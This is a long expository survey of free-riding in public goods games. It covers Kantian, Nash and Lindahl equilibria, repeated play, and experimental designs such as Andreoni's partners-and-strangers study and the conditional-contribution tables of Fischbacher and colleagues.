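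Proportional changes matter when people differ. Roemer (2018) also describes a simple Kantian equilibrium, in which everyone gives the same amount, and that amount is what each person would most like everyone to give. It is efficient if it exists. It doesn't exist in the example, because the richest person would like everyone to give 30 and the poorest would like everyone to give 5. If all five incomes were 34, each person would like everyone to give 17.

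When everyone gives half their income, the free-rider rate is 0% and the group provides 85 of the good, compared with 40% and 35 at the Nash equilibrium. Comparing rates alone can miss a difference in provision, since with five equal incomes the rate would be 0% under both concepts. The gap between the two outcomes also does not predict that a group will move from one to the other. If everyone else gave half their income, the richest person's best reply would be to give 2.5 instead of 30, and each of the others' best reply would be to give nothing. A group needs taxes, binding agreements or members who reason differently to stay at 85.

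### Can Nash players exploit Kantian players?

Sloev and Lianos (2026) show in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* that, in a two-player game, a Kantian player does badly against a Nash player. Suppose each unit that either player gives is worth 10 to both, and giving x costs the giver x²/2. A Nash player gives 10 whatever the other does. Two Nash players earn 150 each, while two Kantian players each give 20 and earn 200. When a Kantian meets a Nash player, the Kantian gives about 16.2 and earns 131, less than if both had played Nash. The Nash player earns 212, more than either member of a Kantian pair.

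Sloev and Lianos reply that the result depends on the level from which contributions are scaled. Suppose Kantian players multiply only the part of each contribution above the Nash level of 10. A Nash player gives nothing above that level, so multiplying that part leaves it at zero, and the Kantian can no longer imagine the other player giving more. The Kantian's best choice is then also to give 10, and both earn 150. Two Kantians can still give 20 each and earn 200 each. A Kantian therefore never earns less than a Nash player, and earns more when matched with another Kantian.

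This removes the exploitation, but only under three assumptions. Two Kantians who each give 10 also pass the new test, so the argument assumes that they settle on the better equilibrium. It also assumes that players can recognise each other's type, and that the Nash level does not depend on what the other player gives. The resulting players behave much like someone who cooperates with cooperators and otherwise acts selfishly, which may describe people more realistically than unconditional Kantian giving.

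Moving the starting point also changes how much each person gives. If the five people in the example multiply only what they give above their Nash contributions of 25, 5, 5, 0 and 0, they still reach a total of 85. But the richest person now gives 38 instead of 30, those with 40 give 18 each instead of 20, and the others give 7.4 and 3.7 instead of 10 and 5. Each person's payoff is 0.42 higher than in the Nash equilibrium.

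### Would unequal players agree to join?

Even if everyone keeps to an agreement, a poorer person may prefer the Nash equilibrium. In *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality*, Sloev and Lianos (2026) find that when two people have the logarithmic payoffs of the five-person example, the poorer one gains from Kantian giving only if the richer one's income is less than 5/4 of the poorer one's. The richer person always gains.

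Each person's payoff is the amount of the public good multiplied by their own private consumption. If two people have incomes of 40 and 50, they give 10 and 20 in the Nash equilibrium, and each has 30 of the public good and 30 of private consumption. If each gives half their income instead, they have 45 of the public good, but the poorer person keeps only 20. The poorer person's payoff is 900 either way, so that person is indifferent between the two outcomes. With incomes of 30 and 60, giving half lowers the poorer person's payoff from 900 to 675, because that person gives nothing in the Nash equilibrium and now gives 15.

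Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004), in *Lindahl vs. Cournot Nash*, already found the same limit for Lindahl equilibrium, as one would expect if the two concepts are equivalent. With two people, both gain if each has between 4/9 and 5/9 of the total income. They separate two effects. The group gets more of the good, which helps everyone, but the costs shift, usually from richer people to poorer ones. Anyone who pays a smaller share of the cost than in the Nash equilibrium must gain, while someone who pays a larger share may lose.

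The 5:4 limit does not carry over to larger groups. In the five-person example, the richest person has six times the income of the poorest, yet everyone gains when each pays half their income. Buchholz and colleagues prove that if a group is copied often enough, everyone in it will prefer the Lindahl outcome, since under-provision gets worse as the group grows. With logarithmic payoffs, three copies are always enough.

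A large group can still have losers if incomes are unequal enough. In the group with incomes of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 166, the Nash equilibrium already provides 83 of the good. Moving to 85 would cost each of the four poor people half of their income for only 2 more units. Nishimura (2025), in *Kantian Equilibrium, Income Inequality, and Global Public Goods*, similarly concludes that when richer and poorer countries trade pollution permits, the Lindahl outcome does not necessarily leave every country better off than having no agreement, contrary to the economist Uzawa's claim.

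Sloev and Lianos suggest that the richer person pay the poorer one to join. With incomes of 40 and 52, the poorer person would refuse to switch to Kantian giving. If the richer person first hands over 4, leaving incomes of 44 and 48, both are better off under Kantian giving than in the original Nash equilibrium. Sloev and Lianos show this only for inequality slightly above the limit, but with two people and logarithmic payoffs, some division of the total income always makes both better off. If both give half, the products for the two people add up to a quarter of the square of their total income, however it is divided, and they add up to less than this in any Nash equilibrium. Getting the richer person to pay first is harder than finding such a division.

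### Disagreement about the scale

People who agree to act as they would want everyone to act may still disagree about what counts as acting in the same way. Sloev and Lianos compare a rule that multiplies everyone's contribution by the same factor with one that multiplies what everyone keeps by the same factor. For incomes of 40 and 50, both rules lead to 45 units of the good. Under the first, the two people give 20 and 25. Under the second, any division of the remaining 45 is an equilibrium, and the obvious choice is an equal split, in which each keeps 22.5 and they give 17.5 and 27.5. The poorer person prefers the second rule and the richer person the first.

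Whether players scale their contributions or what they keep can change the free-rider rate as well as the division of the costs. In the five-person example, if they scale what they keep, any allocation in which private consumption adds up to 85 is a Kantian equilibrium. The people with incomes of 20 and 10 could therefore keep everything, while the other three keep 18.3 each. The group would have the efficient amount of the public good and everyone would be better off than in the Nash equilibrium, but the free-rider rate would still be 40%. A paper that reports a rate of zero for Kantian equilibrium should state that this assumes the players scale their contributions.

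*The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) goes further and proves that any efficient outcome in which everyone contributes can be a Kantian equilibrium if the scale starts from suitable minimum contributions. Sloev and Lianos see this as an advantage, because a society can choose the outcome it considers fair and then set the minimums that lead to it. But the concept is weak as a prediction, because unless something fixes the minimums in advance, it implies that the outcome will be efficient but gives little indication of who will pay for it.

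### Playing once and playing repeatedly

In the linear game, nobody gives in equilibrium if the players meet once or for a known number of rounds. Giving can be an equilibrium if there is always a chance of another round. Suppose each of the four players gives all 20 tokens as long as everyone has done so, and gives nothing after anyone gives less. A player who stops giving earns 44 tokens instead of 32 in that round, a gain of 12, and 20 instead of 32 in every later round, a loss of 12 each time. Stopping brings no expected gain if each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another, because the player then expects at least one more round on average.

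The folk theorem describes all the payoffs that such threats and promises can support. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) uses a version in which sufficiently patient players can sustain any average payoffs that some sequence of contributions produces, provided each player gets at least as much as they could guarantee themselves whatever the others did. The resulting equilibria are subgame perfect, meaning that following the plan is in each player's interest even after someone has broken it, so the threats are credible.

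In the four-player linear game, a player can guarantee 20 by keeping everything, so any pattern that pays each player more than 20 on average can be an equilibrium. The players could take turns, with one giving 20 tokens each round while the other three give nothing. The giver earns 8 and the others earn 28, for an average of 23. Two, three or all four players could also give in each round. The theorem therefore allows free-rider rates of 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% in the same game, as well as 100%, where everyone gives nothing forever.

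When four players take turns contributing, the free-rider rate also depends on the period over which it is measured. Three of the four free-ride in each round, a rate of 75%, but over the whole game everybody gives the same amount and nobody is a free rider. A paper on repeated play needs to state whether it counts free riders by round or over the whole game.

Wang and colleagues apply the theorem to pairs of players with 48 tokens between them in each round. Either each player gets 24, or one gets 36 and the other 12, and in some versions one player's contributions are more productive than the other's. In their linear games, nobody gives in the one-shot equilibrium. With repeated play, both players giving everything is an equilibrium in four of the five versions. It is not an equilibrium when the player with 36 tokens is the less productive one. Each token that player gives adds 1.3 to the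 shared pot, and each token the other player gives adds 1.9. If both gave everything, the pot would hold 69.6 and each would get 34.8, less than the 36 the richer player can have by giving nothing.

Their threshold games do not need repeated play. Each player gets a reward of 20 if the pair's contributions reach a set level, which is 24 tokens when the players are identical. Any split of exactly 24 in which neither player contributes more than 20 is an equilibrium of the one-shot game, so both players contribute at least 4 and nobody free-rides. Both players contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, since one player alone would have to contribute 24 for a reward of 20.

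If one player's tokens count three times as much and the level is 48, that player can reach it alone by giving 16, which is worth doing for a reward of 20. It is then no longer an equilibrium for both players to give nothing, but it is one for that player to give 16 and the other nothing, a free-rider rate of 50%. If the players instead have 36 and 12 tokens and the level is 24, they could give 12 each or half of what they have, 18 and 6. Wang and colleagues suggest that the richer player may prefer equal amounts and the poorer player equal proportions, so the pair may fail to agree on either.

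Repeating a game thus matters most where the one-shot equilibrium has no giving. Comparing free-rider rates in one-shot and repeated play can show whether the prospect of meeting again changes behaviour, but it is a weak test of the folk theorem. A lower rate in repeated games fits the theorem, as does Wang and colleagues' finding that students in the repeated linear games gave more than half of their tokens. But equal rates would fit too, because giving nothing in every round is still an equilibrium of the repeated game.

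## Running a contribution experiment

Experimenters set the payoffs, so they know the equilibrium and efficient contributions before anyone makes a decision. Most use the linear game, in which players give nothing in equilibrium and everything at the efficient outcome.

Marwell and Ames (1981), in *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?*, tested two versions of the free-rider hypothesis, a distinction they took from an earlier paper by Brubaker. The weak version is that groups relying on voluntary contributions will provide less than the efficient amount of a public good, and the strong version is that they will provide virtually none. The equilibrium of the five-person example, 35 out of an efficient 85, fits only the weak version. In a linear game, a group that holds back even one token is enough to confirm the weak version.

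Marwell and Ames ran their experiment by telephone and post. They gave 225 tokens each to 32 high school students in Madison, Wisconsin, and told them they belonged to a group of 80. Students earned 1 cent for each token they kept, while each token they gave earned about 2.2 cents for the group, split 80 ways. A student who gave everything would therefore give up $2.25 and get back about 6 cents, but if all 80 gave everything, each would earn $4.95. An experimenter went through the instructions with each student until the student understood them, and the students then had a day or two to decide. They gave 42% of their tokens on average.

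The same design, with one or two features changed at a time, produced these results:

| What Marwell and Ames changed | Share of tokens given |
|---|---|
| Unequal tokens, or unequal shares of the group's earnings | 53% |
| Group account worth almost nothing below 8,000 tokens | 51% |
| The same threshold rule in groups of four | 60% |
| Players who had taken part before, with doubled payoffs | 47% |
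| Payoffs five times as high | 28–35% |
| A second chance to give, after news of the first stage | 46–50% |
| Group earnings that the group had to spend together | 84% |
| First-year economics graduate students, with doubled payoffs | 20% |

The figure for groups of four leaves out players who would have gained by providing the good alone. Those players gave 87%.

Before seeing such results, five of six scholars whom Marwell and Ames consulted had said that theory clearly supported the strong hypothesis. Only the economics students came close to it. Marwell and Ames suggested that economics may attract people who think this way or teach them to, but they had only 32 students and no data from before the students enrolled, so they could not separate the two explanations. The fall in giving at higher stakes is also uncertain, because the results depended on which interviewer telephoned the participant.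 Most experimenters now avoid that problem by using computers.

All of these players decided only once or twice. Marwell and Ames accepted that economists would want to see what happened when people faced the same decision repeatedly.

### Rounds and feedback

When the linear game is repeated, its prediction of zero contributions holds only if players know when the game will end, so an experimenter testing this prediction has to announce the last round. Each round also needs a fresh endowment that players cannot carry over. Otherwise players could keep a token in round 3 and contribute it in round 9, and the rounds would no longer be the same game.

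Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, ran a ten-round version with groups of five. Each player had 50 tokens per round. A token was worth 1 cent to the player if kept and half a cent to every member of the group if given, a marginal per-capita return of 0.5. The *Subjects' Instructions* described the experiment as a study of investment behaviour and promised payment in cash. This neutral wording avoids hinting that giving is the right thing to do. Thirty players, called partners, stayed in the same group throughout. Forty others, called strangers, joined a new random group after every round.

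| Round | Partners: share of tokens given | Partners who gave nothing | Strangers: share of tokens given | Strangers who gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 17% | 51% | 15% |
| 4 | 38% | 23% | 44% | 15% |
| 7 | 26% | 40% | 36% | 23% |
| 10 | 12% | 70% | 24% | 43% |

Surveys from the 1990s, including one by John Ledyard, found that giving typically averages 40–60% of the endowment in one-shot games and in the early rounds of repeated ones, where it then falls towards the equilibrium. Andreoni reports that, under some conditions, more than 80% of the players in an earlier experiment by Mark Isaac and James Walker gave nothing in the tenth round. So the strong hypothesis predicts a first decision very poorly and a tenth one better, and a ten-round average alone hides the change.

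In round 10, the last round, 21 of the 30 partners (70%) gave nothing, but only 11 (37%) were free riders. Nobody gave in two of the six groups, so the ten players there had no one else's gift to benefit from.

Feedback affects what a repeated game can test. Andreoni's players learned the group's total and their own earnings after each round. Without that information, they could not have learned from experience how the game worked. If they had also seen each person's contribution, players who stayed in the same group could have responded to particular people. Any feedback links the decisions within a group, so the experimenter has fewer independent observations than players.

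### Fixed or reshuffled groups

Giving might decline because players need several rounds to learn that they earn more by keeping their tokens. It might also decline because players give strategically at first. Suppose Ben understands the game but thinks Ana may not. If he gives nothing in round 1, he shows her that keeping tokens earns more, and both lose the gains from several rounds of giving. He may therefore do better by giving early and stopping near the end.

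Andreoni designed the two kinds of group to separate these explanations. Strangers have no reason to give strategically, because most of the people who see this round's total will be in other groups next round. If strategy explained early giving, partners should have given more than strangers. Instead, partners gave less in every round, averaging 16.6 tokens compared with 20.7 for strangers.

In one of his two sessions, Andreoni then announced a surprise restart with another ten rounds. If players had learned to keep their tokens, the restart should have made no difference. The partners returned almost exactly to their round 1 contributions. The strangers' contributions rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5, then fell to 5.3 two rounds later. He concluded that neither learning nor strategy accounted for the decline. The restart ended after three rounds because he could not afford more, and he advised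 other experimenters against this sort of deception.

Later experiments disagreed about whether partners or strangers give more. Rachel Croson's replication, *Partners and strangers revisited* (1996), used groups of four and found that partners gave more, as the strategic explanation implies. Of the 13 comparisons that Andreoni and Croson counted in *Partners versus Strangers* (2008), four found that strangers gave more, five found that partners gave more, and four found no difference. Partners responded more strongly to the restart in both Andreoni's experiment and Croson's. Andreoni and Croson were most convinced by the explanation that reshuffling does not change preferences but makes choices more erratic, which could push the average either way in a small sample.

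They still recommend reshuffling when the prediction comes from a one-shot equilibrium, since fixed groups play a repeated game, which the prediction does not cover. Reshuffled players can still meet again, though. Andreoni's strangers read that they had very little chance of being grouped with anyone more than once, but with 20 people in random groups of five, a player meets any given person about twice in ten rounds on average. Even careful assignment could not have prevented repeat meetings, because the five members of a first-round group have only four groups to go to in the second round, so at least two of them must meet again. Avoiding repeat meetings for even two rounds takes at least as many groups as each group has members, or 25 people for groups of five.

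Reshuffling also leaves fewer independent observations, because once players have mixed, everyone in the session may have influenced everyone else. Andreoni's 30 partners formed six separate groups, while his 40 strangers formed only two separate sessions.

### Group size, return and payment

In the linear game, the predicted contribution is zero for any group size, as long as the marginal per-capita return stays between 1/n and 1. If contributions change with the return or the number of players, something other than money-maximising is affecting them. An experimenter who adds players has to choose between holding each player's return constant and holding the group's total return constant.

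*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) compared groups of 4 and 10 with returns of 0.30 and 0.75. Players gave more when the return was higher. At the same return, groups of 10 gave no less than groups of 4, and possibly a little more. Larger groups free-rode more only if the extra members lowered the return.

Isaac and colleagues extended the design to groups of 40 and 100, with 1,908 students in 87 groups. At a return of 0.30, these larger groups gave more on average than groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75, size made no visible difference. The large groups gave about as much at a return of 0.30 as at 0.75, although giving fell in groups of 40 at a return of 0.03. These results contradict the common belief that free-riding must get worse in larger groups. They are less surprising given that members of larger groups had more to gain if everybody gave. With 50 tokens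 each and a return of 0.30, the difference between everybody giving and nobody giving is 10 cents a round for each member of a group of 4 and $14.50 for each member of a group of 100.

In *Cooperation in Small Groups*, Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013) also found that giving rose with group size when the return was low, this time with groups of four and eight.

The method of payment complicates the result for large groups. A cash session with 40 people cost over $900, so Isaac and colleagues paid most of their students in course credit. They took each student's earnings as a fraction of the range between the lowest and highest possible earnings, and multiplied it by 3 to get the number of points added to the student's final mark. The predicted contribution is still zero under this formula, but students lose fewer points by giving in larger groups, because the highest possible earnings rise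 with the number of other people who might give. At a return of 0.30, giving every token in all ten rounds would lower a student's mark by 1.3 points in a group of 4 and by 0.07 points in a group of 100.

In three sessions with groups of 40, players paid in cash gave more than students playing for credit in groups of the same size, so the formula cannot be the whole explanation. But three sessions is a small sample, and one reused players from the other two.

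The credit experiments also lasted for weeks, with several days for each round, and a student who failed to log on gave nothing by default. In the groups of 100, defaults made up roughly 35–45% of decisions from round 6 onwards. In the two such groups whose tenth-round choices Isaac and colleagues plotted, 37% and 39% of students gave nothing, so nearly all of these non-contributors may have been absent. The students who took part must have given an average of around half their tokens or more to produce the overall average of 30–40%. An experimenter who wants a free-rider rate should record missing decisions separately from zeros.

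### When the prediction is zero

In the linear game, the equilibrium contribution is zero and nobody can give less, so a player who misreads the instructions, gets bored or presses the wrong key can only err by giving too much. If everyone is selfish but one decision in five is a random choice from 0 to 50 tokens, the group gives 5 tokens per player on average, or 10% of its endowment. This is close to what Andreoni's partners gave in round 10. An experimenter therefore cannot tell from the average or the number of givers whether the players were generous or careless.

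Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993), in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, dealt with this by varying the prediction between giving nothing and giving everything. Players made ten decisions in groups of four before changing groups. Each token given was worth 3, 6, 10 or 15 points to every member, depending on the session. The value of a token kept was a random number from 1 to 20, drawn afresh for each player and each decision. If a token given is worth 10 points to each member, a player who would get 14 points for keeping a token should keep it, and a player who would get 6 should give it.

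Players who drew a low number but kept their tokens reduced both their own earnings and the group's, which only spite or error can explain. They did this in 4% of the decisions in which giving was the dominant strategy, and the rate stayed about the same across rounds and as players gained experience.

One set of sessions isolated errors of generosity, which are harder to isolate than other errors. If the group account pays 3 points to each of four players for every token contributed, each contribution is worth 12 points to the group. Contributing a token worth more than 12 points to its owner is therefore wasteful, even for someone who cares about the others as much as themselves. Inexperienced players did this about as often as they made the opposite error. Experienced players did it once in 129 decisions.

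The rule "give the token if it is worth no more than 1.1 times the return from the group account" correctly described 87.5% of decisions. Purely selfish players would use a threshold of 1.0. Palfrey and Prisbrey saw much more free-riding than earlier experimenters had, and contributions declined very little over the rounds. An error rate of about 4% is far too small to produce the 40–60% of tokens that players give in ordinary linear games. But the rate may be higher in those games, where nothing changes from round to round and players have less reason to think about each decision. Palfrey and Prisbrey also ran every session at the California Institute of Technology, whose students may be quicker than most to spot a dominant strategy.

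Another solution is a payoff function that puts the equilibrium inside the range of possible contributions, as in Andreoni's three-player game with an equilibrium of three tokens out of seven. Players can then contribute too much or too little, so errors tend to cancel out. But someone choosing at random from 0 to 7 would give 3.5 on average, which is hard to tell apart from 3. Testing the same players with a low equilibrium and a high one would distinguish random choice from equilibrium play, because the average random contribution would not change with the equilibrium.

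The free-rider count can also be unreliable when some players' equilibrium contributions are close to zero, as in the five-person example. An experimenter could give the players 10, 20, 40, 40 and 60 tokens, then give each player points equal to the total contributed multiplied by the tokens that player keeps. This payoff ranks outcomes in the same way as the logarithmic one, and a player who is unsure what the others will give needs only to guess the average. In equilibrium the three givers each earn 35 × 35 = 1,225 points. If one of the players with 40 tokens gives nothing instead of 5, that player earns 30 × 40 = 1,200 points, only 2% less, and so has little incentive to contribute. If both of these players give nothing, the free-rider rate doubles from 40% to 80%. Larger endowments for these two players would move their equilibrium contributions further from zero and make the count steadier.

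The example does not remove the boundary either, because the players with 10 and 20 tokens are still predicted to give nothing. Suppose all five players miss their equilibrium contribution by 5 tokens, half the time too high and half the time too low, and the two poorest give nothing whenever they would have gone below zero. The average total is then 40 instead of 35. On average two of the five give nothing, as predicted, but half of those zeros come from the players with 40 tokens, who are predicted to give. Checking which players give nothing is therefore a better test than counting them.

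### Unequal incomes and the order of play

Payoffs with an interior equilibrium also make it possible to test the effect of the order of play. Gächter (2009) compared simultaneous and sequential giving in a two-person quasi-linear game, in which Varian's theory predicts that the first mover can give little and leave the other to fund the good. In one version, total giving was lower under sequential play, as predicted, but first movers did not get the predicted advantage. Second movers punished those who gave nothing by giving less than their best reply, and did not reward those who gave. The predictions did well in another version, where the theory predicted that the second mover would free-ride.

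In October 2026, Zhao, Shen and colleagues at Kobe University added unequal incomes in *Simultaneous and Sequential Provision under Endowment Heterogeneity*. Groups of three played with Cobb–Douglas payoffs, which multiply a power of the public good by a power of private consumption. When the two powers are equal, these payoffs lead to the same choices as the logarithmic payoff in the five-person example. They changed how the endowments were divided but held each group's total constant. In some treatments all three players gave at once, and in others the richest gave first and the other two followed together. Each role had the same endowment under both orders, so a difference between them is due to timing. They tested Varian's hypothesis that giving in turn should not raise total contributions.

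The payoff from the five-person example shows how the prediction depends on the endowments. The table lists illustrative incomes that add up to 120, starting with the richest player.

| Incomes | Contributions if all give at once | Total | Contributions if the richest goes first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 40 | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 0, 13.3, 13.3 | 26.7 |
| 60, 40, 20 | 26.7, 6.7, 0 | 33.3 | 10, 15, 0 | 25 |
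| 100, 10, 10 | 50, 0, 0 | 50 | 50, 0, 0 | 50 |

With equal incomes, a player who goes first becomes a free rider, raising the free-rider rate from 0% to 33%. With moderate inequality, having one player go first leaves the rate unchanged but reduces the amount of the good by a quarter. With extreme inequality, timing makes no difference because the richest player pays for everything either way. *Endogenous Timing and Income Inequality in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* proves a similar result for two donors, who are indifferent between giving together and giving in turn when their incomes are extremely unequal. An experiment with only very unequal groups could therefore find no effect of timing and still be consistent with Varian's theory.

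In the table, inequality also raises the predicted total when everyone gives at once. Zhao, Shen and colleagues review previous experiments and report mixed results, but an overall tendency for inequality to reduce giving, with poorer players often giving a larger share of their endowment than richer ones. Most of that evidence comes from linear games, however, where the theory predicts zero giving for every distribution of endowments. Cobb–Douglas payoffs allow a stronger test because they yield a prediction for each player's contribution as well as the total. Within each order of play, Zhao, Shen and colleagues found that giving matched the theory in some respects but not in others.

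Their review includes evidence that going first can raise contributions when it conveys information. In a two-person linear game by Potters and colleagues, leaders knew what the public good was worth. Sequential play raised contributions significantly when followers did not know the value, and made no significant difference when they did. A large first gift can show others that the good is valuable, so charities have a reason to announce a lead donor. Varian's model leaves out this effect because everyone in it already knows the payoffs.

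### Inequality in linear and threshold games

Wang and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, with 16 treatments and more than 1,600 students at Beijing Normal University. Ten treatments used pairs and six used groups of four, with equal or unequal endowments and productivity. Half the treatments used the linear game and half used the threshold game.

Participants played about 20 rounds with one partner, then switched roles and played again with someone new. After each round they saw what their partner had given. Linear games ended at random between rounds 20 and 25 so that players could not plan for a last round, and Wang and colleagues analysed only the first 20. The random ending makes contributing an equilibrium in most of the linear treatments, so the experiment does not test the strong hypothesis.

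In the linear games, pairs with equal endowments gave about 70% of their tokens, whether or not one player was more productive. So did pairs in which the richer player was more productive. Giving was significantly lower when only the endowments differed. It was lowest, at about 55%, when the richer player was less productive, the only treatment in which full giving is not an equilibrium. Contributions did not decline in any of the five treatments, but they did decline among Andreoni's partners, who knew which round was the last.

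Pairs gained most from the public good when the richer player was more productive. Both players gave everything in 43.5% of rounds in that treatment, compared with 18.3% when the richer player was less productive. With unequal endowments, richer players gave more tokens than their partners but a smaller share of what they had. Players tended to give more after their partner had given more, which is consistent with reciprocity sustaining the giving.

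Inequality had the opposite effect in the threshold games. Pairs with unequal endowments reached the threshold less often, even if the richer player was the more productive, and many missed it or overshot it in the early rounds. The most common choice in every treatment was for each player to give half, which is exactly enough to reach the threshold. This was wasteful when the richer player's tokens counted triple, because that player could have reached the threshold alone with fewer tokens in total. In a substantial proportion of these pairs, only the richer player contributed. Unequal players may disagree about which equilibrium is fair, and if both give a little less than the other expects, the pair gets nothing.

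Three of the five threshold treatments for pairs reuse data from an earlier experiment, so the comparison between equal pairs and those with both kinds of inequality mixes two rounds of data collection and calls for some care. The drop in success with unequal endowments alone avoids this problem because both sides of that comparison come from the older data. The groups of four provide further support. Groups with unequal endowments also gained less than equal groups in the threshold game, and groups whose richer members were more productive also gained most in the linear game.

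Wang and colleagues also treat each pair in each session as a separate observation, although every participant belonged to two pairs. Someone who had a selfish partner in the first session may have given less in the second, so the two observations may not be fully independent.

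## Sorting players into free riders and conditional contributors

In the last round of Andreoni's experiment, 70% of the partners gave nothing. Some may have been free riders who would never give. Others may have been conditional contributors, who give more when others do, and who had stopped because they expected the rest of the group to stop. *Conditional Cooperation* (Gächter, 2007) describes how such people cooperate or shirk depending on what their group does. Whether a player gives nothing in a round therefore depends on their expectations as well as their preferences.

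So far, the term "free rider" has described an outcome, but sorting players requires a description of the person. A free-rider type gives nothing, however much the others give. Such a player is not always a free rider in the earlier sense. In a group of four free-rider types, nobody gives, so there are no free riders. A conditional contributor who wrongly expects the others to give nothing also gives nothing, and becomes a free rider for that round. To tell the types apart, an experimenter has to find out what each person would give at every level of giving by the others.

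### The contribution table

Fischbacher and colleagues did this with a version of the strategy method, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967. Players state in advance what they would do in each situation that could arise. The game was the four-player linear one, with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 per token, and it ran as follows:

1. Players read the rules and answer ten control questions about the payoffs.
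2. Each player chooses an unconditional contribution without knowing what the others will give.
3. Each player fills in a table with 21 rows, one for each average amount the other three might give, from 0 to 20 tokens. In each row the player enters what they would give in that case.
4. A participant throws a four-sided die, which picks one member of each group. That member's contribution comes from their table, and the other three give their unconditional contributions.

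Suppose three members give 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the die picks the fourth member. That member entered 5 in the row for 6, so they contribute 5 and their unconditional contribution doesn't count. The group's total is 23 tokens, which pays 9.2 to each member. The fourth member earns 24.2 and the others earn 25.2, 23.2 and 21.2.

Players have a reason to fill in the table honestly because the die gives each table a one-in-four chance of counting. If a player's table counts, the row that applies depends only on what the others have already chosen, so the player does best to enter in each row the amount they would want to give in that case. If the tables never counted, players could appear generous without giving anything up. A purely selfish player enters 0 in all 21 rows, because each token given returns only 0.4 to the giver. The students played only once, so they had no reputation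 to build.

The unconditional contribution is a poorer guide to a person's type. The free-rider types gave an average of 2.0 tokens, and the spread of their contributions implies that at least one of the 13 gave 15 or more. Fischbacher and colleagues note that a selfish player might give something if they expected the fourth player's table to reward it, but the incentive is weak. Giving one more token raises the average of the three by a third of a token. If the fourth player matches the average, the giver gets back 0.4 × 4/3, or 0.53 tokens. The giver would gain only if the fourth player added more than 4.5 tokens for each one-token rise in the average.

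### How the shares depend on the sorting rule

The experiment had 44 students from the University of Zurich, none of them studying economics. Fischbacher and colleagues sorted their tables into four groups.

| Type | What the table looks like | Players | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional contributor | Entries rise with the others' average | 22 | 50% |
| Free-rider type | 0 in every row | 13 | 30% |
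| Hump-shaped | Entries rise until the others give about 10, then fall | 6 | 14% |
| Other | No clear pattern, or the same small gift in every row | 3 | 7% |

A table counted as rising if its entries never fell as the others gave more, or if they dipped in places but had a positive rank correlation with the others' average, significant at the 1% level. Rank correlation measures how consistently two lists of numbers rise together. Most conditional contributors gave less than the others. Only 11.9% of their entries were higher than the average they were responding to.

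A stricter rule would have produced a very different result. Only four players, or 9%, matched the others exactly in every row, and 16 players, or 36%, had entries that never fell. A rule based only on whether entries ever fall can also be too generous, because it would include a player who enters 0 in the first 20 rows and 1 in the last, and who would therefore hardly ever give anything. The rule for free riders is strict, and it excluded one player who gave a single token in every row.

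Later experimenters applied the classification rules inconsistently. In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) reclassified more than 7,000 individual observations from 17 replications using a refined definition. Conditional contribution was still the most common pattern, free-riding was frequent, and hardly anyone gave a substantial amount regardless of what others gave. Herrmann and Thöni (2009) found about as many conditional contributors in Russia as Fischbacher and colleagues had in Switzerland, but a different distribution of the other types.

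Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) classified 38.8% of participants as matching the others' contributions exactly or almost exactly. That is about four times the share of exact matchers in the Zurich experiment. Including near matches probably explains much of the gap, though the two studies also had different participants. A paper that reports a share of conditional contributors should therefore state how closely a player had to follow the others to be counted.

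The payoffs also affect how players are sorted. Because the 21-row table takes time, some researchers instead use a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player moves first and the other responds. *Conditional cooperation* (2023) describes this as a way to sort players with only three questions. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (2022), Baader, Gächter and colleagues had people play eight such games with different payoffs. Few second movers were conditional cooperators in all eight, and most changed strategy between games. They cooperated conditionally more often when defecting gained them less and hurt the first mover more. In a linear game, a higher return has both effects, because keeping a token then gains the player less and costs the others more. A free-rider share measured at a return of 0.4 may therefore not hold at 0.7, even among the same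 people.

### Why contributions decline

Suppose a group has one free-rider type, who gives nothing, and three players who each give the average of what the other three gave in the previous round. If these three players each give 10 in round 1, they each give 6.7 in round 2 and 4.4 in round 3. Their gifts continue to fall by a third each round, to 0.3 in round 10. An observer who saw only round 10 might take all four players for free-rider types.

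Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social preferences, beliefs, and the dynamics of free riding*, tested how far player types explain the decline in contributions in real groups. In their experiment, 140 students filled in contribution tables and also played ten rounds in groups that changed every round. In each round the students also stated how much they expected the others to give, and earned a little extra if they were right. Half the sessions began with the table and half with the ten rounds, and the order did not significantly affect the tables.

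In their tables, 55% of the students were conditional contributors, 23% were free-rider types, 12% were hump-shaped, and 10% fitted no type. These shares did not differ significantly from those of 2001. Only 14% of the students gave nothing in all ten rounds, so some free-rider types must have contributed in at least one round.

Contributions fell in all six sessions. Free riders help to explain the decline, but contributions could fall without them. In the students' tables, the average contribution was 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 for each token the others gave on average. If everyone followed that average table and expected the others to repeat their last contribution, a group that started at 8 tokens each would give 4.4 each in the second round and settle near 1.7, the only amount at which each person gives as much as the others.

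Real contributions fell more slowly because the students only partly updated their expectations and gave more than the amounts in their tables, especially in early rounds. After each round, their new belief was about 0.415 times what the others had just given, plus 0.569 times their own previous belief, plus 0.118. Someone who expected the others to give 10 would give 5.2 according to the average table, but 7.4 according to the equation that Fischbacher and Gächter fitted to actual play. The table below shows both calculations for a group of identical average players who start by giving 8 and, in the slower case, expect the others to give 10. The last column is the straight line that best fits the real contributions.

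| Round | Following the average table, expecting a repeat of the last round | Using the fitted equations for beliefs and giving | Trend in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

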